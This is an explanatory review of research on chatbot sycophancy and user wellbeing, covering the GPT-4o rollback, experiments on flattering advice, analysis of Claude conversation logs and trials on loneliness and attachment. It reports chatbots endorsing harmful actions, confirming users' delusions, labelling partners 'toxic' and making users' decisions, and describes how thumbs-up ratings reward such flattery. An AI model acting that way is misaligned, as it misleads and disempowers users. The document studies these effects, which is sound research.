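This takes a lot of work; the main study by Röttger and colleagues required about 2.9 million ratings. A team with such data can train a model to predict what readers would think, as Röttger and colleagues did. Their model's predictions of how a writer's position would come across were off by about 6 points out of 100 on average. That error is too large for judging a single paragraph when the typical exaggeration is smaller, but the errors could largely cancel out over thousands of paragraphs if they do not lean in one direction.

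Blind readers cannot detect a change in the writer's opinion. If an assistant persuades someone that social media is harmful and then helps them say so, the text accurately represents their new opinion. Testers therefore have to survey writers' opinions separately, preferably before the writers see any suggestions. Asking just before the task may make people stick to their first answer, which is why the second Cornell experiment asked weeks earlier. The first experiment mixed the final question with questions on unrelated topics so that participants would not guess what the researchers were looking for.

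## Why do users approve of chatbot conversations that may harm them?

A chatbot that tells users they are right may please them while misleading them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did both, and the company released it partly because users had liked it.

### The decision to release GPT-4o

The A/B test was favourable, and OpenAI's automated tests before the release also generally looked good. Some expert testers had misgivings, mainly about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem. The release process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that work into a release test.

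The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI had been monitoring user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend, so users may have helped expose a problem that the A/B test had missed.

The reward signal based on thumbs ratings was one of several changes in the update. Others involved memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's account includes no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs ratings, so it is plausible but unproven that they contributed.

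OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also considered an extra testing phase in which volunteers could give direct feedback.

### Sycophantic advice about personal conflicts

OpenAI did not report how the update affected users' judgement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, then experimentally tested the effects of sycophantic advice.

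When people asked for personal advice, human replies endorsed their actions 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points, or about 87%. These rates count only replies that took an explicit stance, typically 885 of 3,027 per model. When the models took a stance on a harmful action, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document, they endorsed it 47% of the time. A typical model took a stance on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful actions, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of them.

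The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the study's preprint that the models could give only one of two verdicts. A model choosing at random would have sided with the poster 50% of the time, so this result can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement.

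The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

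The table shows how many points higher or lower people's answers were with the sycophantic replies. Trust was measured on a scale from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone also varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
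| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

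These differences are between a sycophantic chatbot and a disapproving one, so they do not show how sycophantic advice compares with no advice. The disapproving version could have caused much of the one-point difference in the live chat by making people doubt themselves. Participants may also have rated that version lower because it told them off. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had good reason to feel sure of themselves.

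Participants' descriptions of the sycophantic chatbot help explain why they approved of it. Some called it "objective" or "fair", and the preprint reports that such comments were about as common as they were for the disapproving chatbot. At least some people therefore mistook agreement for an impartial assessment. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their ratings but did not significantly change its influence on their judgement.

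### Why agreement can feel like evidence

Suppose a user is 60% sure that a colleague is plotting against them. The user thinks a chatbot would agree 80% of the time if this were true and 40% if it were false. When the chatbot agrees, the odds double from 1.5:1 to 3:1, and the user becomes 75% sure. If the user treats two more agreeing replies as independent evidence, the odds rise to 12:1, or 92%.

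Now suppose the chatbot would agree 90% of the time whether or not there was a plot. Its agreement is then no evidence of a plot, and the user should still be 60% sure. But the user sees the same words in both cases and may give a thumbs up because the reply felt insightful. A user who knows that the chatbot usually agrees can discount its agreement and pay more attention to any facts or objections it raises.

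*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) suggests that many users discount a chatbot's sycophancy. In the study, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument for the user's leaning than one against it, and the gap was 59 points for the chatbot told to be more sycophantic.

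Compared with no chatbot, the ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of 249 researchers surveyed expected AI advice to push such people further apart. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with correct answers. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence, but did not push people apart compared with no chatbot.

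This study includes a comparison with no advice, which the experiments on personal conflicts lack, and it is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can still be useful. It doesn't show whether the same is true when someone asks if they treated a friend badly. A chatbot can supply facts about an investment even while flattering the user, but in a quarrel it usually gets only one side's account.

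### How much flattery users want

Participants in that study rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already flattering. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies earned higher ratings than disapproving ones. The results can both be right because the studies made different comparisons.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy before agreement ended up correct 82% of the time, the version with no special instructions 60%, the mildly sycophantic version 45% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

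The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. On five-point scales, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from those of the default, so users did not measurably reward extra flattery. They also did not penalise the version that was worst at standing by correct answers.

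They may have had no chance to see that weakness, because they were discussing opinions rather than facts. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed modest differences between the default and sycophantic versions. The accuracy-first instructions may have changed the chatbot's tone as well as how often it disagreed, so people may have rated it lower partly for being blunt. They gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, even though the accuracy-first instructions told it to be respectful.

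Developers may find it hard to change a model's tone without also changing how often it agrees with users. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) describes a way to measure this side effect. The researchers asked the original and the warmer model each question twice, once alone and once with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. If a model gets the question wrong both times, that counts as ordinary error. If it answers correctly the first time but switches to the user's wrong answer the second time, the user's belief has influenced it. This method separates mistakes from flattery, which the Reddit test could not do.

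Other evidence suggests that users like validation only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) found that trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell as replies became more validating. In an experiment described in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, people discussed self-driving vehicles with chatbots that differed in whether they adapted to the person's views and whether they paid compliments. People could often sense when a chatbot was trying too hard to please. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the same experiment, agreement without flattery increased trust. A company that follows its user ratings might therefore remove the compliments and keep the agreement, which is harder to notice.

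Some people notice sycophancy only after they have relied on it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines what ChatGPT users wrote about it online. Some lost motivation and questioned their work after realising that they had built their confidence on flattery. Others said that validation had helped their mental health. People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their posts can't show how many users do. But the posts suggest that a rating collected straight after a conversation can miss harm that the user recognises later, and that some validation helps people.

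### Ratings after a warning

A warning might help users see the problem before they give a rating. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner above the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a version which added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The rest saw either no banner or one that said only that the chatbot was an AI.

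Both sycophancy warnings reduced trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the warning and the kind of trust. They also made people less likely to say they would use it again. Neither warning significantly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. People felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them.

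Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed people's perceptions but not the chatbot's influence. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The estimated reductions in how right people felt were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much smaller than some of the statistically significant reductions in trust. The data are also compatible with reductions of about 0.2, which is more than the 0.15 the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. The study does show that a company could lower its trust ratings with a banner and still not know whether it had protected anyone's judgement.

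### Searching conversation logs for harm

Experiments can isolate a cause, but researchers have to assign the topics, and the conversations usually last a few minutes. Conversation logs show what people choose to discuss with a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of disempowerment potential: a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

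- **Reality distortion potential:** the chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases, it confirmed delusions, for example by declaring a user's account of being stalked by a network of conspirators "CONFIRMED".
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements over to the chatbot. Some users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and the chatbot labelled partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the users themselves valued.
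- **Action distortion potential:** the user lets the chatbot make personal decisions or carry them out. In some conversations, it wrote every message to a romantic interest and said how many hours to wait before sending it.

Asking a chatbot for help does not by itself count as disempowerment. A user who gets advice on wording a difficult message but decides what to say keeps control of the action. The researchers also distinguish disempowerment from losing a skill, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they use GPS is not disempowered by their definition.

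The analysis took four steps and did not require anyone to read the raw conversations.

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. It also rated circumstances that might make harm more likely, such as the user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to the chatbot.
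3. The larger model wrote a structured summary of the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group without identifying anyone.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 such cases. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, but each kind still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

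The most common way Claude could distort users' beliefs was by validating what they already thought, most often about what other people were thinking. Claude rarely invented the falsehoods itself. Users usually asked for the validation and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. It is unsurprising if these users give satisfied ratings, because they asked for the validation that may harm them.

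The exact rates depend on the classifier, and the researchers caution against treating them as precise. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would meet it for all but the severe ones. Rates of rare events are also sensitive to false alarms. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations severe, those errors alone would amount to about 0.05% of all conversations, not far below the highest rate reported. The rates could also be too low, since the screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations in a validation test.

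A conversation with the potential to disempower a user may not harm them, because they can ask for a moral verdict and then ignore it. The researchers therefore also looked for signs that distortion had happened, which they call actualised disempowerment. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions because of conspiracy theories that Claude had validated. Others had sent messages drafted by Claude and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements in this sample.

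The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot. The logs also can't show what a user would have believed or done without Claude. And because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not follow effects that build up over weeks.

### How users rated these conversations

The researchers applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They then compared the share of thumbs up among conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm to the share among all rated conversations.

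| What the classifier found | Distorted beliefs | Distorted value judgements | Distorted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | Above average | Above average | Above average |
| Signs that distortion had happened | Above average | Well below average | Well below average |

Users tended to approve of conversations in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and to disapprove of those in which they had acted or judged against their own values. The researchers' explanation is that people can hold a false belief without knowing it, while the signs that someone had acted or judged against their values often included regret.

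The method may have produced some of this contrast. A typical sign of a distorted belief was a user telling Claude "you've opened my eyes", and someone who writes that is likely to give a thumbs up. A typical sign of a distorted action was "you made me do stupid things", which is already a complaint. If a user sent an unsuitable message and remained pleased with it, the classifier could not detect this unless something else in the conversation revealed it. The low ratings therefore show that users give poor ratings after recognising a distorted action, not that they generally recognise one.

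The higher ratings for conversations with only the potential for disempowerment are harder to explain this way, because the classifier did not need any sign of gratitude or regret to flag them. The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so it does not seem to come only from users giving a thumbs up to kind conversations about relationships and a thumbs down to code that does not run. But the ratings still may not mean that users like being disempowered, because the average within each area includes conversations in which Claude misunderstood or refused the request, and those probably lower it.

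Users also rated whole conversations, so their ratings do not show what they thought of the particular reply that might have misled them. Someone could approve of a conversation for its 20 helpful replies but dislike the one that declared their partner abusive. The data also do not show how the same person would have rated a reply that asked for their own view. The experiments on sycophancy allow that comparison, so their results matter here even though their chatbots were artificial. Together, the ratings and the experiments make it likely that people sometimes approve of replies that mislead them, but they do not show how often.

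The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because it also occurred within the subject areas where such potential was most common. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have submitted ratings to complain about mistakes, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

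### How approval becomes a training signal

Ratings do more damage if a company trains on them. Companies commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a preference model, to predict those choices. They then use the preference model's scores as the reward when training the chatbot.

This can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose 55% of people prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one. A preference model that learns this will give the flattering answer a slightly higher score every time. If the answers differ in no other way, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring answer will flatter everyone, including the 45% who preferred the plain one. Glickman and Sharot's neural network exaggerated a slight bias in much the same way. In practice, answers also differ in accuracy and clarity, and companies combine several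 reward signals, so the effect should be weaker.

*Who's in Charge?* tested whether a real preference model encourages disempowerment. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which replies supported disempowerment. For example, if a user asked for a moral verdict, a disempowering reply simply gave one, while a reply that wasn't disempowering might ask what mattered to the user.

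The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, in which a preference model scores *N* replies and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger *N* gives the preference model more influence. If a share *p* of replies is disempowering and the draws are independent, there are three simple cases.

- A preference model that always avoids disempowering replies will pick one only if all *N* are disempowering, which has probability *p*ᴺ.
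- One that always prefers them will pick one unless none is available, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.
- One that is indifferent will pick them at the original rate, *p*, however large *N* is.

With *p* at 30% and four replies to choose from, the three rates would be about 1%, 76% and 30%. The researchers plotted the first two cases as reference lines and compared them with a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model's line stayed roughly flat, which means it didn't increase the share of disempowering replies much, but didn't reduce it either.

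This result is more reassuring than the thumbs ratings alone, but it doesn't show that training on ratings is safe. The standard preference model was also trained to favor honest and harmless replies, which may have offset users' taste for validation. A preference model trained only on thumbs ratings might behave differently, and the researchers did not test one. A flat average could also hide a preference for disempowering replies to some requests and against them for others. As the judge, Opus sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, which would make a weak preference harder to detect.

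The flat line also means the standard preference model offered little protection. If 30% of a chatbot's replies to such requests make the user's decision for them, choosing the highest-scoring reply would leave the share at about 30%. To lower that share, the researchers suggest training preference models that explicitly take users' empowerment into account, using information about how people fare in the longer term as well as how satisfied they are at the time.

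## How can psychological effects that build up over weeks be measured?

Researchers have to follow people over time to learn how they fare. A rating taken after one answer records what someone thought of that answer. Loneliness, attachment and dependence develop over many conversations, and things other than the chatbot also affect them. A student who gives every reply a thumbs up may still be lonelier by the end of term, perhaps because of the chatbot or a break-up.

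### What a trial over time adds

Suppose a chatbot company asks new users how lonely they are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average falls from 50 to 46 in a month. The chatbot may not have caused the drop, because people may sign up when they are at their loneliest, and many would have felt better anyway. If the average for similar people without the chatbot fell from 50 to 45 over the same month, the chatbot left its users one point lonelier than they would otherwise have been: (46 − 50) − (45 − 50) = 1.

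A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Comparing the groups repeatedly over several weeks shows whether an effect grows or fades. Researchers can also measure outcomes other than how much people like the AI, such as loneliness or time spent with friends.

The choice of comparison group also matters. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the University of British Columbia's summary of its own research, describes a trial with 296 first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

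### Varying a chatbot's friendliness by degrees

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots designed to befriend people make them attached, and whether this benefits them. At its friendliest, the chatbot joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences of its own and told users more about itself over time. At its coldest, it was formal and avoided all of this.

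The researchers controlled the model's friendliness with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is another list that is added to them to change the model's behaviour. The researchers trained their vector, *v*, on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They replaced the activations *h* in one layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, with *h* + λ*v*. The trial used five values of λ, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's normal behaviour) to +1 (friendliest).

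The trial used steering instead of simpler written instructions because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different style mid-conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. But steering also affected sycophancy. As the steering setting increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

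The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults who resembled the population in age, gender and race. For four weeks, they talked to their assigned chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional topics or UK policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. They took measurements on three schedules:

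- **At every conversation**, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. Those discussing emotional topics also reported their mood before and after.
- **Every week**, they answered questions about attachment, such as whether they felt understood and whether they were sad that the week's conversations were over.
- **Before and after the month**, they completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being. The researchers combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health.

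The table compares people given the two friendlier settings with people given the two colder ones. Differences are in points out of 100, except for health scores, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome | Friendlier minus colder | What happened during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Little change in the gap |
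| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | The benefit of friendlier chatbots declined |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with friendlier chatbots |
| Sadness that conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with friendlier chatbots |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) | Measured only before and after |
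| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | Measured only before and after |

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking something, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but people sometimes keep checking a phone they have stopped enjoying. A satisfaction rating measures liking. If people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, their ratings would fall as their usage rose, and a company that treats return visits as approval would count the increased usage as a success.

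In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier chatbots became slightly less engaging with each session, by 0.17 points, while colder ones became more engaging, by 0.19. These two changes, about equal in size, considerably narrowed the 11-point gap between them. Ratings from a first session would have exaggerated the preference for friendliness, but people still had that preference after 20 sessions, so a company that collected ratings for longer would still have chosen a friendly chatbot.

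Liking and attachment both peaked at a friendliness setting of about +0.5, below the maximum. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model matched a setting of about +0.28, already fairly close to the peak.

First impressions can also mislead. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li et al., 2025), 110 people who already used AI companions chatted with a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companion, but from the third week their perceptions of the two began to converge.

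The evidence on wanting is less clear than the evidence on liking. Kirk and colleagues relied mainly on the weekly question about sadness, and most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good. That changed the meaning of the question. Participants were also losing paid work, which may have saddened some of them. Neither change explains the six-point difference between friendlier and colder chatbots, because conversations and payments ended the same way for everyone. But sadness at a parting can reflect affection as much as craving. The trial also fixed the number of conversations, so participants couldn't show that they wanted more by having more.

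The researchers added one behavioural test at the end. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did it. Those who did had reported much more sadness about the conversations ending (66 points, against 36 for the rest). However, friendlier chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than colder ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest chatbot.

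Kirk and colleagues also classified people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the researchers describe as signals of dependency. Wanting rose in about 68% of participants and liking fell in about 41%, so if the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of people would have shown this pattern by chance (0.68 × 0.41). The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The classification also used only the direction of change, so a tiny drop in liking counted as much as a large one.

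The comparison between groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that one more person would show the pattern for every 23 people given a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one. If the friendlier chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the colder one discussed politics, it would be one more person for every 11.

### A better mood without better health

Averaged over the month, friendlier chatbots improved people's mood by about 2.5 points more than colder ones did. The mood benefit fell by 0.12 points per session with friendlier chatbots and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 with colder ones. At those rates, the friendlier chatbots' advantage would have shrunk from about 3.3 points in the first conversation to 1.8 in the last.

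A five-minute mood score would have been slightly better with the friendlier chatbot every time, but after a month of these small improvements, the health questionnaires showed no benefit. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any average effect was close to zero.

This result doesn't show whether using a chatbot affects health, since everyone in the trial used one. To study that, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people, who had a single session with a chatbot and answered the health questions about a month later. People who had discussed politics for four weeks had slightly better emotional health than this group (by 0.09 SD), while people who had discussed emotional topics did not differ from it. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so these comparisons are only suggestive. The difference for the politics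 group also doesn't quite match the paper's summary, which says that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit.

People randomly assigned to discuss emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those assigned to discuss politics, although they had found their chatbot more likeable in the first session. If the comparison with the single-session group is right, the emotional conversations did no harm, but the people who had them missed out on a small gain.

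Some effects may appear only after repeated use. After a month, people with friendlier chatbots scored about five points higher on believing that AI systems are really conscious. Among people who had only one session, the difference was one point and not significant. But they answered a month after that session, so an early effect could have worn off.

### A chatbot compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the non-AI control group that Kirk and colleagues lacked. They assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Participants sent in screenshots as proof.

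Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group did report a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. The researchers interpreted this as a stronger desire to connect with other people, but it could equally mean that the chatbot left people wanting something it did not provide.

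With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, so its null results are much weaker evidence of no effect than those of Kirk and colleagues. It includes a better test of wanting, because participants were free to stop when the three weeks ended. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. For people who had not sought out an AI companion, Replika was less habit-forming than Wordle and the other word games. This doesn't contradict the finding that friendlier chatbots create more attachment than colder ones, since both could be less habit-forming than a popular game.

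The trial also shows why researchers should not simply ask people whether a chatbot has helped them. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they did not score significantly better than other participants on the social health questionnaire.

### When people choose how much to use

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial they ran for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

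Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did time spent with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The revised analysis, from October 2025, found no significant effects of voice or topic on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

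This last result is a correlation, because the researchers set a minimum amount of use and left the rest to the participants. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more as a result. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations were also small. OpenAI's account of the trial reports that voice was associated with better well-being when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for a long time every day. That finding has the same problem, because the researchers assigned voice but not the amount of use.

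To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of chatbot use, for example by capping some at five minutes a day and encouraging others to spend an hour. Participants in the trial averaged just over five minutes a day with the chatbot, and all of them averaged less than half an hour.

### A year with Character.AI

Researchers have mostly had to rely on surveys to study people who use chatbots heavily and by choice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Half of the original group had already used the app for more than a year.

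People who used the app intensively at the start tended to do so a year later as well, and more intensive use a year later went with lower well-being. Early use was therefore indirectly associated with lower well-being a year later (a coefficient of −0.03, just significant). On that estimate, someone whose use was one SD above average at the start would have well-being about 0.03 SD lower a year later by this route. Early use did not directly predict lower well-being a year later once the researchers had accounted for earlier well-being and later use (also −0.03, but not significant).

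The researchers propose that time with chatbots replaces time with other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the measurements of chatbot use, time with others and well-being all came from the second survey. Somebody who lost touch with friends during the year might have turned to Character.AI afterwards. The first survey didn't measure time spent with other people, so the study can't show that heavy users' social time had fallen.

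*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a similar study, which followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The direction of the association depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, people whose chatbot use increased went on to become lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, with no significant effect in the other direction. A company that used only one of these measures would miss one of the two associations.

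### Why the trials and surveys disagree

| Study | What the researchers assigned | Length | Loneliness or well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendliness and topic | 4 weeks | No effect of friendliness; slightly worse emotional health with emotional topics |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 3 weeks | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | 4 weeks | No significant effects; heavier voluntary use went with worse outcomes |
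| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | About a year | Heavier use went with slightly lower well-being |

The trials mostly found no effect on well-being, while worse outcomes appear where people chose how much to use a chatbot. One explanation is that people who are already struggling use chatbots more. Another is that harm requires more use than a few minutes a day for a few weeks, in which case the trials were too short and involved too little daily use to produce it. Both may be true, and none of these studies can distinguish between them.

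The trials could also have missed harm to a minority. Suppose a friendlier chatbot left 5% of its users worse off by 0.8 SD, a large effect, and did nothing to the rest. The average would fall by only 0.04 SD, which is within the margin of error of the trial by Kirk and colleagues. OpenAI reports that emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group of users, and that its effects may therefore not be noticeable in averages for the whole platform.

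### What happens when participants leave

Any study that follows people over time loses some of them. In the Character.AI study, 743 of the 1,182 participants did not return. About 700 of them had stopped using Prolific, the website for paid studies where they were recruited, so the researchers could not invite them back.

Even so, the people who returned for the second survey were, on average, lighter users and less happy to begin with than those who didn't. A person whose use of the app was one standard deviation above average had about 37% lower odds of returning, and a person whose well-being was one standard deviation above average had about 27% lower odds. Comparing the average well-being of everyone in the first survey with the average of those who answered the second would therefore make it look as though well-being had fallen, even if no individual had changed.

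Average satisfaction can also rise because dissatisfied users leave, even if the remaining users are no more satisfied than before. Suppose 600 users rate a chatbot 4.5 out of 5 and 400 rate it 2.5, for an average of 3.7. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second still use it a year later, and their ratings haven't changed, the average will be 4.1.

Estimates of harm can be too high or too low. Suppose a chatbot harmed 118 of the original 1,182 users (10%), and 439 people returned.

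- If the harmed users tended to leave, and only 20% of them returned, they would make up about 5% of the second survey.
- If they tended to stay because they had become dependent, and 60% returned, they would make up about 16%.

Without assumptions about the missing people, we could learn very little from the data. If 10% of the 439 had come to harm, the share among all 1,182 could range from 4% (if none of the missing people had) to 67% (if all of them had).

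Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with a Heckman correction. They used each person's first-survey responses and the number of tasks the person had previously completed on Prolific to estimate how likely the person was to return, then used this estimate to adjust the later results. The number of completed tasks is useful because it strongly predicted who returned but probably has little to do with how chatbots affect people. The correction still depends on assumptions about how people's unmeasured reasons for leaving relate to their well-being, and these assumptions can't be confirmed from the data.

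Fewer participants drop out of trials that are short and pay them to stay. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the end, and the rate did not differ between groups. Equal dropout rates make bias less likely but don't rule it out, since a cold chatbot might drive away lonely people while a friendly one drives away as many contented people.

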